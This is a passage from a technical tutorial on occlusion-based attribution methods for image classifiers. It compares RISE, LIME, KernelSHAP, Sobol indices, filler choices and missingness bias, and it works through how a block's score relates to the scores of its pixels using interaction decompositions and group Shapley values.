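| B and C | 10 |
| A, B and C | 10 |

Removing either A or B leaves the score at 10, because the other block still shows a fish. Both therefore get a removal score of zero, the same as plain water. Removing the weed lowers the score to 8, so the weed gets 10 − 8 = 2, the highest removal score of any block. These scores are correct, since neither fish is necessary while the other remains, but a reader who took the map as a guide to what the network uses would wrongly conclude that it recognises goldfish by pond weed.

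### Hiding random sets of blocks

Hiding several blocks at once solves this, since some of the copies will show A without B.

RISE hides about half the picture at a time. Petsiuk and colleagues draw a seven-by-seven grid of zeros and ones, each equally likely, enlarge it smoothly to a little more than the size of the picture and cut out a piece at a random offset. The result is a mask M with values from 0 (black) to 1 (untouched). With N masks, the score of pixel λ is

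S(λ) = [1 / (N × E[M])] × Σ_k f(x ⊙ M_k) × M_k(λ),

where E[M] is the average mask value, here ½. Apart from the soft edges, as *Explaining by Removing* points out, this is the mean output over the copies in which the pixel is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues avoid masking each pixel independently for two reasons: slight scattered changes can swing the output in the way an adversarial attack does, and 50,176 separate pixels allow far more masks than anyone could sample adequately.

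In the goldfish picture, the four cases with A visible score 8, 8, 10 and 10, so A gets their average, 9. B also gets 9, C gets 8 and D gets 7. The blocks containing the fish now rank highest. D's score is not zero because a block with no effect receives the overall average, so only the differences between RISE scores are meaningful.

LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced, fits a linear model to the outputs:

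v(S) ≈ β₀ + Σ_j β_j z_j,

where z_j is 1 if block j is visible and 0 if not. The coefficient β_j is the block's score. The blocks are usually superpixels, and Agarwal and Nguyen give the default settings as 50 superpixels and 1,000 random copies. If all combinations count equally, β_j is the mean output with the block visible minus the mean with it hidden. For A that is 9 − 5 = 4, where 5 is the mean of 0, 8, 2 and 10. B also gets 4, C gets 2, D gets 0, and β₀ is 2. The model predicts 12 for the complete picture, whose actual score is 10, because a straight-line formula cannot express "one fish is enough".

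LIME normally gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and in this example that weighting brings the blind spot back. If each hidden block divides a copy's weight by four, the coefficients of A and B fall from 4 to 1.6, below the weed's 2. If each hidden block divides the weight by a larger factor, the coefficients of A and B move closer to zero, the value they get when blocks are removed one at a time.

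KernelSHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), also fits a linear model but chooses the weights so that the coefficients are Shapley values. A block's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when the blocks appear one after another in random order. A appears before B in half of all orders and then adds 8. In the other half it adds nothing, so its value is 4. For a set of s visible blocks out of d, the weight is

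w(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)],

where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) writes the whole problem as minimising

Σ_S w(S) × (β₀ + Σ_{j in S} β_j − v(S))²

over all sets except the empty and the full one, with two constraints: β₀ must equal the score of the empty picture, and β₀ plus all the coefficients must equal the score of the full picture. The block scores therefore add up to f(x) minus the baseline's score, as they do in Integrated Gradients. In the example, 4 + 4 + 2 + 0 = 10.

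With two fish, the Shapley values happen to match the coefficients of the equally weighted fit. With a third fish in another block, KernelSHAP would give each fish 8/3 (about 2.67), while the equally weighted fit would give each only 2. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compares the Shapley weights with LIME's usual weights and finds that the choice of weights significantly changes how non-linear effects are divided.

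Another approach looks at variance. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) uses Sobol indices, which statisticians developed to find out which inputs make the output of a complicated model vary. The total index of block j is

T_j = E[Var(output, with every block except j held fixed)] / Var(output).

Across the eight cases the output has a mean of 7 and a variance of 13. Switching A on and off changes nothing when B is visible. When B is hidden it moves the output between two values 8 apart, a variance of 16. The average is 8, so A's total index is 8/13, or 0.62. A simpler index, the first-order one, counts only the change in the average output when A goes on or off and gives 4/13, or 0.31. The gap between the two is a sign that A's effect depends on another block. (Since variances are never negative, the indices cannot separate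 a block that raises the score from one that lowers it.)

| Block | Remove it alone | Keep it alone | RISE | Linear fit, equal weights | Shapley value | Total Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fish | 0 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 0.62 |
| B, fish | 0 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 0.62 |
| C, weed | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.08 |
| D, water | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The random-set methods try only a sample of the possible combinations, so their maps all contain sampling noise. Petsiuk and colleagues show RISE maps with spurious patches in the background, and Agarwal and Nguyen found that LIME maps change when only the random seed changes. RISE and LIME still beat a sliding 64-pixel square in Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion test on ResNet50, with areas under the deletion curve of 0.108, 0.122 and 0.142 respectively (lower is better), though their blocks also differ in shape.

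### What goes in the gap

All these formulas contain v(S), which is undefined until we choose what fills the hidden blocks. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) describes three simple choices: a constant colour such as the average, random noise drawn separately for each pixel, and a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of up to 10 pixels. A fourth option is to inpaint the blocks with a generative model.

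None of these replacements is neutral. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* that a grey pixel indicates the colour grey, not an absence of information. Black may mean "nothing here" in images of handwritten digits on a black background, but no colour does so in photographs.

Agarwal and Nguyen compared four ways of filling the hole left by removing an object from an image. They cut the bird out of each of 1,000 photographs along its outline, filled the hole, and measured how often an Inception-v3 network still classified the image correctly.

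| What fills the outline of the bird | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The bird itself | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Blur clearly leaves a lot of evidence behind. In another set of 2,000 pictures, the target class still had an average probability of 0.32 after the entire image was blurred. Grey keeps the bird's silhouette. A wrong answer can mean that the evidence is gone or that the filler itself caused the error, and accuracy alone does not show which. Agarwal and Nguyen take the low figure for inpainting as a sign that it removes the evidence more thoroughly, but by that standard noise would be the best filler.

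A more principled approach is to average over everything that might plausibly have been in the gap:

p(class | x without Q) = average of p(class | x with Q replaced by q), over contents q that are likely given the rest of x.

Zintgraf and colleagues built prediction difference analysis on this idea. According to Yi and colleagues, the method draws ten samples for each gap from a Gaussian distribution and scores the block by the fall in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The Gaussian samples look nothing like real image content, so Yi and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with a neural network that predicts each 8 by 8 patch from the 24 by 24 area around it.

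Averaging over likely content also changes what the score measures. Yi and colleagues note that a region then scores highly only if it is both relevant to the class and hard to predict from its surroundings. A single pixel is nearly always predictable, so its replacement will be almost the same as the original and its score will be low, however much the class depends on it. This is another reason to work with blocks. Sarpong and Commey similarly note that, for Shapley values, filling gaps from a fixed pool of content gives the same scores as filling them with content that fits the visible part only if the features are independent, and neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

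### The objection from unnatural images

A photograph with a grey square in it is unlike the images the classifier was trained on, so the score may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because evidence was removed.

Agarwal and Nguyen describe a network that assigned a photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.832 for the right class. The probability fell to 0.391 when a grey square covered part of the car, and to 0.003 when the car was in view but patches of the background were greyed out. Taken at face value, these results would mean that the background matters far more than the car. Yi and colleagues found the same pattern with Gaussian filler in a picture of a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse. Replacing the bird lowered the probability from 0.44 to 0.19, and replacing a piece of background lowered it to 0.16.

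Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this effect missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out 16 by 16 patches in ImageNet photographs and ran a ResNet-50 on the results. As they removed more patches, the predictions shifted towards a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", that fit the pattern of black squares better than the photograph. The predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of the changed predictions were unrelated to its content. LIME's grey superpixels have a similar effect. In 100,000 altered copies of 200 photographs, Agarwal and Nguyen found that about 20.5% got one of three labels: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom.

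This affects the explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet-50 with eight baseline colours and found that the highest-scoring patches agreed across colours hardly more than they would in random maps. Blacking out the patches LIME ranked highest also changed the network's answers no faster than blacking out random ones.

Fong and Vedaldi accept that such artefacts are part of a network's behaviour, and one could argue that this makes the scores accurate, but they want to explain how the network works under normal conditions. They had seen how easily artefacts can dominate the results. When they had an algorithm search for the mask that most reduced the network's output score, filling masked areas with a constant colour, it drew sharp shapes in the sky instead of deleting the pole in the picture.

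### Filling the gap with plausible content

If unnatural-looking images are the problem, a natural-looking filler should reduce it. Agarwal and Nguyen replaced the grey in the sliding square and in LIME with the output of DeepFill, an inpainting network, and changed nothing else. The table shows areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Places365 is a dataset of scene photographs.

| Method | ImageNet, grey | ImageNet, inpainted | Places365, grey | Places365, inpainted |
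|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | 0.1996 | 0.1769 | 0.2560 | 0.1944 |
| LIME | 0.1355 | 0.1171 | 0.1919 | 0.1582 |

A random map scored 0.2083 on ImageNet and 0.2151 on Places365, so the grey sliding square was barely better than chance on objects and worse than chance on scenes. Inpainting widened its small lead on objects and moved it ahead of chance on scenes. But the deletion test also replaces pixels with a constant colour, so it is open to the same objection. Gains were smaller in a test that does not alter the picture. When Agarwal and Nguyen used the maps to draw a box around the object, inpainting reduced the error rate from 41.9% to 38.95% for the sliding square and from 28.05% to 26.55% for LIME. A box around the whole picture gives an error rate of 39.7%.

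The most direct evidence comes from squares placed outside the object's box. Across 1,000 ImageNet pictures, a 53-pixel grey square there changed the probability by 0.09 on average, while the same square filled by inpainting changed it by 0.04. More than half of the original effect therefore came from the grey fill. Some of the remaining 0.04 may be real, since networks do use backgrounds.

Inpainting has its own drawbacks. If a square covers the middle of the freight car, the inpainter fills it with more freight car, because both ends are still visible. The score then hardly falls, so the block looks unimportant even though the network may rely on it heavily. Inpainting also needs enough context. When Agarwal and Nguyen used an inpainter to replace the background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks to the scenery. Inpainting therefore suits methods that remove one block much better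 than those that keep only one.

### Networks that tolerate gaps

Vision transformers allow a block to be removed without filler. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. The later layers can process any number of tokens, so one can remove a block by leaving out its tokens. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 has no equivalent because it slides its filters over a complete grid.

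Jain and colleagues found that a small vision transformer treated in this way kept its original prediction even after large parts of the picture were removed, and that when the prediction did change, the new one was usually related to the old. LIME maps no longer depended on the baseline colour, because none was used. Removing the patches that LIME ranked highest now changed predictions faster than removing random ones. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) relies on the same property and illustrates it with partly masked pictures that vision transformers classify correctly and ResNet-50 does not.

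A steady answer could also come from a network that ignores most of the picture, so it does not prove that the network handles gaps properly. Better evidence comes from Jain and colleagues, who retrained both networks on pictures with half of the patches missing, so that gaps were no longer unusual. Retraining changed the ResNet-50's behavior a lot and the transformer's very little. It also made LIME's maps of the ResNet-50 clearly better than random ones, but those maps describe the retrained network. Using a transformer or a retrained copy therefore does not help explain an existing ResNet-50.

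Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a much cheaper repair that leaves the network as it is. They start from a vision transformer that finds tumours in brain scans and switches to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant areas, with the tumour still in view. (Transformers have the bias too if one blacks out patches instead of dropping tokens, though Jain and colleagues found less of it than in a ResNet.) Their method, MCal, passes the logits z through a linear correction,

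R(z) = Wz + b,

and fits W and b so that the corrected answer for an altered picture matches the network's answer for the intact one. Because the bias grows with the share of the picture that is hidden, they fit a separate correction for each share. On medical images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining or changing the architecture did, and LIME and SHAP rankings for the brain scans improved.

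If a linear formula applied to the outputs can undo most of the bias, the network may still be extracting the right evidence from the visible patches and only skewing its final answer. However, Sridhar and colleagues measure bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class before and after the alteration, so a network that swapped "tumour" and "healthy" on every scan would show no bias if the two were equally common. The correction is also fitted to restore the original answer even when the random patches cover the tumour and the answer should change. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the correction needs a million numbers, which makes overfitting a real risk.

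### More meaning, more damage

A large block can contain a face or a wheel, while a small one contains some fur or paint. Shi and colleagues warn that very small parts carry too little meaning for a network to respond to. But when a method removes one block at a time, a larger block also replaces more of the picture. The 53-pixel square that caused trouble outside the object covers 5.6% of a standard image. It has a longer border than a small square and leaves more for an inpainter to fill in. Part of the larger fall in the score is therefore probably an artefact, which grows with block size just as the effect of real evidence does.

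By contrast, random sets of blocks hide about half of the picture whatever the block size. Jain and colleagues tried patches from 14 to 56 pixels wide and found missingness bias in the ResNet at every size, but less of it with very large patches. This may be because larger patches have less border for the same hidden area and look less like a crossword. Hiding a quarter of a 224 by 224 pixel picture takes 49 squares 16 pixels wide or four squares 56 pixels wide. If none of them touch, the small squares have 3,136 pixels of border in total and the large ones have 896.

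## Why a block's score differs from the sum of its pixels' scores

Even if a filler removed a block's content without leaving artefacts, the block's removal score would usually differ from the sum of the scores for removing its pixels one at a time, because the effect of one pixel can depend on whether another is present. Simple algebra gives the size and direction of the difference.

### Effects of single pixels and effects of sets

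Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, give the example of a classifier that scores pictures for "study room" by the formula

f = 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book,

where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is not. The book adds 3 points whatever else is there, which is an independent effect. The other 2 points need all three objects, and taking away any one of them loses both points. This is an interaction effect.

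Once we choose a baseline, we can split any classifier's target score in this way. As before, v(T) is the target score when only the pixels in the set T are visible. The effect of a set S, written J(S), is what remains of v(S) after we subtract the score of the empty picture and the effects of all the smaller sets inside S. Written out in full,

J(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T), summed over all sets T inside S, including the empty set and S itself,

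where |S| is the number of pixels in S. For one pixel this is v(a) − v(nothing), and for two it is v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(nothing). Adding the effects back together recovers every score:

v(T) = v(nothing) + Σ J(S), summed over all non-empty sets S inside T.

Game theorists call J(S) the Harsanyi dividend. Deng and colleagues derive it from the Taylor expansion, which writes a smooth function as a sum of products of powers of its inputs. They prove that all the products involving exactly the pixels in S add up to J(S). A network with ReLUs is not smooth, so the expansion does not strictly apply to it, but the formula above still does because it uses only the network's outputs.

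In the photograph with two goldfish, the same formula works with blocks in place of pixels. Each fish has an effect of 8, and the weed has an effect of 2. The pair of fish has an additional effect of −8, because the second fish adds nothing once the first is visible. All other effects are zero.

A real photograph has too many sets of pixels for anyone to list the effect of each one. The decomposition is still useful because it shows how different scores for the same block must be related, whatever the effects are.

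### Four scores for one block

Let B be a block and S a nonempty set of pixels. Suppose S has s pixels, k of them inside B, and touches m blocks. These three numbers are enough to describe how S lies across the partition.

Hiding all of B removes every effect whose set S includes a pixel in B and leaves the others unchanged. The block's removal score is therefore the sum of J(S) over all sets S that include a pixel in B.

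Hiding a single pixel removes every effect whose set contains that pixel. If we hide each pixel of B in turn and add up the results, we count J(S) k times, once for each pixel of S that lies in B.

A pixel's Shapley value is its average contribution when pixels appear in random order. It divides a set's effect equally among the set's members, so each pixel gets J(S)/s, and the pixels of B together get k/s of the effect. If we instead treat each block as one player, the Shapley value divides the effect equally among the blocks, and B gets 1/m of it.

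| Score for block B | Weight of each J(S) that touches B |
|---|---|
| Removal of the whole block | 1 |
| Sum of single-pixel removals | k |
| Sum of pixel Shapley values | k/s |
| Shapley value of the block as one player | 1/m |

Subtracting the first row from the second gives the gap between the two removal totals:

sum of single-pixel removals − removal of the block = Σ (k − 1) × J(S).

An effect that involves only one pixel in block B adds the same amount to the block's score as to the sum of the single-pixel removal scores, however many pixels it involves outside B. The difference between the two comes entirely from effects that involve two or more pixels in B. The sum is larger than the block's score if these effects are positive and smaller if they are negative.

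### Three small pictures

In the following examples every pixel has the value 1 and the baseline is 0.

In the first picture f = 10ab, with both pixels in the same block. The only effect is J(a, b) = 10. Removing either pixel lowers the score from 10 to 0, and so does removing the whole block. The single-pixel drops therefore sum to 20, while the block's drop is 10. Integrated Gradients averages each pixel's slope as the picture fades in. The slope for a is 10b, which rises from 0 to 10 and averages 5. Pixel b also scores 5, so the two scores sum to 10.

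In the second picture f = 10(a + b − ab), so either pixel is enough for the full score. The effects are 10 for a, 10 for b and −10 for the pair. Removing either pixel alone leaves the score unchanged, so the single-pixel drops sum to 0, but removing the whole block again lowers the score by 10. The slope for a is 10(1 − b), which falls from 10 to 0 during the fade, and Integrated Gradients again gives 5 + 5 = 10. The plain gradient is zero at both pixels, which is another case of saturation.

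In the third picture, one block contains a1 and a2, the other contains c, and f = 12 × a1 × a2 × c. The single effect of 12 now depends on pixels in both blocks.

| Target score | Block | Single-pixel removals, summed | Block removal | Pixel Shapley values, summed | Block as one player | Integrated Gradients, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10ab | a, b | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10(a + b − ab) | a, b | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
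| 12 × a1 × a2 × c | a1, a2 | 24 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 12 × a1 × a2 × c | c | 12 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

In the first two pictures, all the columns agree except the one for single-pixel removals. These columns agree whenever no interaction crosses the block's border, however complicated the interactions inside it are, because then s = k and m = 1 for every set that touches the block. When an interaction does cross the border, as in the third picture, the block that contains a1 and a2 can score 12, 8 or 6, each correct under a different definition.

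The second case probably describes photographs better, because neighbouring pixels can usually substitute for one another. Their joint effects should therefore often be negative, and the effects of removing each pixel alone should add up to less than the effect of removing the whole block.

*Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2023) uses a variant of the decomposition that represents this kind of redundancy more simply. It keeps the "and" effects, which need every member of a set to be visible, and adds "or" effects, which need only one. The second picture then has one "or" effect of 10 in place of three effects. Hiding a block removes an "and" effect if the block contains any of its pixels, but removes an "or" effect only if the block contains all of them. The two goldfish form an "or" effect of 8 spread over two blocks, which is why each fish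 had a removal score of zero.

### One dimmer for each block

Integrated Gradients has the same sum for a block whether we score its pixels separately or score the block as a single input. The plain gradient has this property too, if we multiply it by the difference between the picture and the baseline. To see why, give each block j a dimmer t_j that fades all its pixels together. Every pixel i in block j then has the value

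x′_i + t_j × (x_i − x′_i),

where x is the picture and x′ the baseline. At t_j = 0 the block shows the baseline, and at t_j = 1 it shows the picture. The target score is now a function g of the dimmers, with one number per block. By the chain rule, its slope for dimmer j is

∂g/∂t_j = Σ (x_i − x′_i) × ∂f/∂x_i, summed over the pixels i in block j.

With all dimmers at 1, the right-hand side is the sum of gradient times (input minus baseline) over the block's pixels. The left-hand side is the same score for the dimmer, since its input minus baseline is 1 − 0 = 1 and its score is therefore just its gradient. So the dimmer's score equals the sum of the pixels' scores for every network that has a gradient at the picture.

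For Integrated Gradients, we turn all the dimmers up together from 0 to 1. This produces exactly the same series of pictures as fading in the pixels, and the equation holds for each of them. Averaging both sides over the fade gives

Integrated Gradients score of dimmer j = Σ IG_i, summed over the pixels i in block j.

The equality still holds, apart from rounding, when a computer averages over a finite number of steps, as long as it uses the same steps for the pixels and the dimmers.

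The pooled score still need not equal the removal score. Both scores are averages of ∂g/∂t_j, but the removal score of block j uses a different series of pictures, in which only dimmer j moves and all the others stay at 1. In the third example, let u be the dimmer for a1 and a2 and w the dimmer for c. Then g = 12u²w, and its slope is 24uw with respect to u and 12u² with respect to w.

| Score | Pictures over which the slope is averaged | Block with a1 and a2 | Block with c |
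|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times (input minus baseline) | The complete picture only | 24 | 12 |
| Integrated Gradients | Both blocks fade in together | 8 | 4 |
| Removal score | One block fades in beside the complete other block | 12 | 12 |

Pooling Integrated Gradients over a block therefore gives a consistent score, but that score describes the block's contribution as the whole picture fades. Measuring the effect of losing one block from an otherwise intact picture requires removing that block.

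### Credit for pixels that take no part

Suppose the block in the first example also contains two pixels, d and e, that the classifier ignores, so that f is still 10ab. Removing the block lowers f by 10. If the map gives every pixel its block's score, d and e get 10 each, although neither affects f, alone or in combination.

Deng and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Under patch occlusion, each pixel's score is the sum of the independent effects of all pixels in its patch and all interaction effects that involve any of them. A pixel can therefore get credit for interactions it isn't part of. The map also counts the effects too often. In the example, each of the four pixels gets the block's full score of 10 points, for a total of 40. Dividing the 10 points equally among the pixels would correct the total, but d and e would still get half of it.

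One paper proposes three principles for a faithful method. An effect should be credited only to the pixels that produce it, the shares should add up to the whole effect, and the scores should account for nearly all of the network's output. The paper concludes that patch occlusion breaks the first two. Removing single pixels breaks only the second, and Integrated Gradients and Shapley values satisfy all three.

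The criticism is right about the map but does not apply to the removal score, because removing the block does cause a 10-point drop. The error comes from treating the block's score as the score of each of its pixels.

The principles are also only loosely connected with performance. Deng and colleagues report that methods satisfying all three principles were slightly better on average at locating labelled objects in ImageNet photographs, but they warn that satisfying the principles does not make a method ideal. In a separate check of their formulas on a small network trained on handwritten digits, the predicted scores for two-by-two patches were within 2.36% of the real ones, even though the calculation left out products of more than two factors. However, the baseline in this check was the picture with random noise added. Higher-order interactions can contribute little when the baseline is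 so close to the picture, so the result does not show that one can ignore them when grey or black replaces a whole block.

### Can one number per pixel predict every removal?

Ancona and colleagues asked whether any attribution map could avoid these conflicts. They defined a property called Sensitivity-n. A map has it if, for every set R of n pixels,

Σ score(i), summed over the pixels i in R = f(x) − f(x without R).

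If n is the number of pixels in the picture, this property is completeness, which Integrated Gradients satisfies. If n is 1, it is the definition of the single-pixel removal score. If a map had the property for every n, you could add up its pixel scores to get the removal score of a block of any shape.

They prove that the methods they studied, which include gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and single-pixel removal, all satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only if the model behaves linearly. The first example shows the core of the proof. Sensitivity-1 requires a and b to score 10 each, since removing either lowers the output by 10 points, but sensitivity-2 requires the two scores to sum to 10, so no single pair of scores can satisfy both.

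The proof wrongly assumes that every non-linear model has a pair of pixels that causes such a conflict. If a picture shows three goldfish and the classifier needs only one, removing one or two changes nothing, so scores of zero satisfy both Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-2. The conflict appears only at n = 3, when all three fish are removed. The conclusion still holds, but a map can pass every test on small sets and fail on a larger one. Linearity is also a stricter condition than single-pixel removal and Integrated Gradients require, since they need only the absence of interactions between pixels. With f = a² + b², both methods give each pixel a score of 1 and predict every removal correctly, while gradient times input gives each pixel 2 and fails.

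Because perfect agreement is impossible for networks with interactions, Ancona and colleagues measured partial agreement. For each picture and each n, they drew 100 random sets of n pixels and computed the correlation between the sum of the pixels' scores and the actual fall in the target score. They varied n from one pixel to about 80% of the picture and averaged over about 1,000 samples from each dataset. The image models ranged from small networks for MNIST digits to Inception V3 for ImageNet photographs.

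Single-pixel removal necessarily had a perfect correlation at n = 1, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. Integrated Gradients did better on large sets. On a shallow, almost linear network that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed and had close to the highest possible correlation for nearly every n. On Inception V3, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even whether a pixel raised or lowered the score.

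On an MNIST image of a zero, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, but single-pixel removal did not. Ancona and colleagues then removed pixels in the order each method ranked them. The single-pixel ranking changed the output faster for roughly the first 20 pixels, and the Integrated Gradients ranking did after that. The researchers argue that no single pixel in the middle matters much, because the others still show that the space is empty, but removing many together lowers the class score.

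This experiment is now mainly of historical interest, and it is limited evidence about blocks because its random sets were scattered over the whole picture, whereas the pixels of a block are neighbours and probably interact more. Correlation also ignores scale, so a map whose sums were always twice the true effect would get a perfect score, even though single-pixel removal makes that same doubling error on 10ab.

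### Blocks as players

If pixel scores do not add up to block scores, one can skip the pixels and compute Shapley values for the blocks directly. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, recommend this for data with many features. With G groups, the value of a group is

Σ [t! × (G − t − 1)! / G!] × [v(T and the group) − v(T)], summed over all collections T of other groups,

where t is the number of groups in T. This is the ordinary Shapley formula with groups in place of single features. The saving is huge: sorting 50 features into five groups cuts the number of terms by a factor of more than 10¹³. KernelSHAP, when applied to superpixels, estimates the same quantity by sampling.

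Jullum and colleagues prove that a group's value equals the sum of its features' individual values under two conditions. The model must be a sum of separate functions, one for each group, so that features in different groups don't interact, and the groups must be statistically independent. They need the second condition because they replace hidden features with values that are likely given the visible ones, so a visible group also carries information about the hidden groups. With a fixed grey or black baseline, the first condition is enough. Inpainting also requires the second, which photographs almost never satisfy.

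When the two results differ, Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sum. It takes longer to compute, and it is not a Shapley value of the game among groups. Individual values also tend to spread the joint contribution of closely related features thinly across them, which makes that contribution hard to notice. The same tends to happen with the pixels of an object.

### Changing the scores by regrouping

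The third example shows a weakness of block values: they depend on how we divide the image. When the block with a1 and a2 counts as one player, it gets 6 points and c gets 6. If we split that block into two blocks of one pixel each, they get 4 points each, 8 in total, and c falls to 4, even though the picture, the classifier and the block that contains c are unchanged.

*Faithful Group Shapley Value* by Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) calls this a shell company attack. The paper is about paying people for training data, where the players are data owners and v is the performance of the trained model. An owner who divides a dataset among several shell companies can collect more money for the same data. Lee and colleagues prove that splitting pays on average if

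U(n + 3) − 3U(n + 2) + 3U(n + 1) − U(n) > 0,

where U(n) is the expected performance with n data points. For three interchangeable pixels and n = 0, the left-hand side is exactly the interaction effect of all three. In 12 × a1 × a2 × c it is 12, and splitting raises the block's total from 6 to 8.

Splitting a block can also lower its total score. Suppose the classifier gives 12 points if at least two of the three pixels are visible. The expression is then −24. The undivided block gets all 12 points, because its two pixels are enough without c, and c alone scores nothing. After the split, each pixel gets 4, so the block's two pixels together get only 8. Lee and colleagues can expect the inequality to hold for training data, because performance tends to level off as more data of the same kind are added. Pixels follow no such general rule, so splitting an image block can raise or lower its total.

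The distortion can be large. Lee and colleagues adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion to 30 logo pictures from each of four brands, then computed how much each brand's pictures had contributed to new logos. When they split the Google pictures and the Sprite pictures each into groups of 20 and 10, both brands got a larger share than Vodafone for logos generated with the prompt "A logo by Vodafone". In a separate test on medical records, they grouped 442 people in seven ways by sex, age and body mass index. Each of the three age groups ranked as the most valuable under at least one grouping.

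Their remedy is to score a group by the sum of its members' individual Shapley values. They prove that this is the only rule satisfying five axioms. The decisive axiom is that a group's value must not depend on how the members outside it are grouped. In the medical records, the sums ranked the youngest group first every time.

Jullum and colleagues and Lee and colleagues thus recommend opposite rules, and we cannot choose between them on mathematical grounds alone. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. The case for the sum is strong for data owners, because the individual data points are real units and someone has an incentive to cheat. It is weaker for images, because a pixel is itself a group of three colour values. In their own experiment, Ancona and colleagues added up the scores of the three colour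 channels for the gradient-based methods, but set all three channels to zero together for removal. The sum also favours whichever block has more pixels in an interaction. If ten pixels in one block and one pixel in another are all essential, the first block gets ten elevenths of the credit, even though removing either block makes the score disappear.

Partition-dependent scores are still a practical risk. In the third example, someone could make c look less important just by dividing the rest of the picture more finely. Integrated Gradients is immune to this because the dimmer for a1 and a2 enters the formula as u², and the square reflects that the dimmer controls two pixels. A Shapley value for blocks depends only on what happens when each block is fully on or off, so it is the same for u² as for u, which are equal at 0 and 1.

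### Compromises between pixels and blocks

The Owen value, which the mathematician Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977 for games in which players have formed unions, divides each effect in two stages. It first splits J(S) equally among the blocks that S touches, and then splits each block's share equally among the pixels of S inside that block. With the three numbers defined earlier, a pixel in the set gets

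J(S) / (m × k).

In the third example, a1 and a2 get 3 points each and c gets 6. Each block's pixel scores now add up to its Shapley value, and pixels that play no part get 0, unlike in a patch-occlusion map. But the Owen value still depends on the partition. Splitting the first block in two raises a1 and a2 from 3 points each to 4 and lowers c from 6 to 4, as before.

Banzhaf values are consistent in a more limited way. They weight every combination of visible pixels equally, so they match the coefficients of the equally weighted linear fit. Zheng and colleagues point out that when two players merge, the merged player's Banzhaf value equals the sum of their separate values. In the third example, each pixel gets 3, and a1 and a2 as one player get 6. The rule fails for mergers of three or more, and the values need not add up to the target score. In this example, the three pixels' values total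 9, but the target score is 12.

One can also look for blocks that the network already treats as units, instead of repairing the scores. Zheng and colleagues trace the conflict between a group's score and its members' scores to interactions that involve only some of the members. They rate each group from 0 to 1 by how much of its total effect comes from interactions that include every member. On artificial functions with known interactions, groups that always acted together averaged 0.948 and groups that never did averaged 0.013. In a film review, the phrase "mesmerizing performances" was rated 0.743 for the language model BERT, while "rivaling blair", which cuts the film title *Blair Witch* in half, was rated 0.425.

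Even when this measure is high, methods of scoring a block can disagree, because Zheng and colleagues define a group's score differently from the Shapley value of the group as one player. The pixels a1 and a2 in the third example always act together and would get a perfect 1, yet their Shapley values sum to 8 while the block as one player gets 6. The measure also takes a lot of computation, since it needs the network's output for every combination of inputs. Zheng and colleagues used ten words per sentence and ten stones per position in the board game Go, which means 1,024 combinations for each sentence or position. Even a coarse grid of image blocks has far too many combinations to try.

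## Block size, shape and position

A block's removal score includes every interaction effect that touches the block, so moving the block's border changes the score. If two neighbouring blocks A and B merge, the new block scores

Δ(A and B) = Δ(A) + Δ(B) − Σ J(S), summed over all sets S with pixels in both blocks.

The last term corrects the same double counting as with single pixels. It makes the merged block's score smaller than the sum of the two blocks' original scores when the classifier needs both blocks, and larger when either block can substitute for the other.

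### Too small and too large

Larger blocks need fewer forward passes and usually get larger scores, but a block with 5 points of evidence for a class and 5 against it scores zero. If one block covers the whole picture, its score is f(x) minus the baseline's score, and the map gives no information about location.

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, demonstrate both kinds of error with a tennis ball on a black background of 224 by 224 pixels. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, sliding squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps, because they never hid enough of it. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the square until it was much larger than the ball, because a larger square touches the ball from more positions. If the map records each score at the centre of the square, a 53-pixel square touches the ball over a span of 71 pixels and covers it completely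 over a span of 35. Blank maps also occur with photographs. For a picture of a white fence, even the 53-pixel square hardly lowered the probability, presumably because the rest of the fence was enough for the classifier to recognise it.

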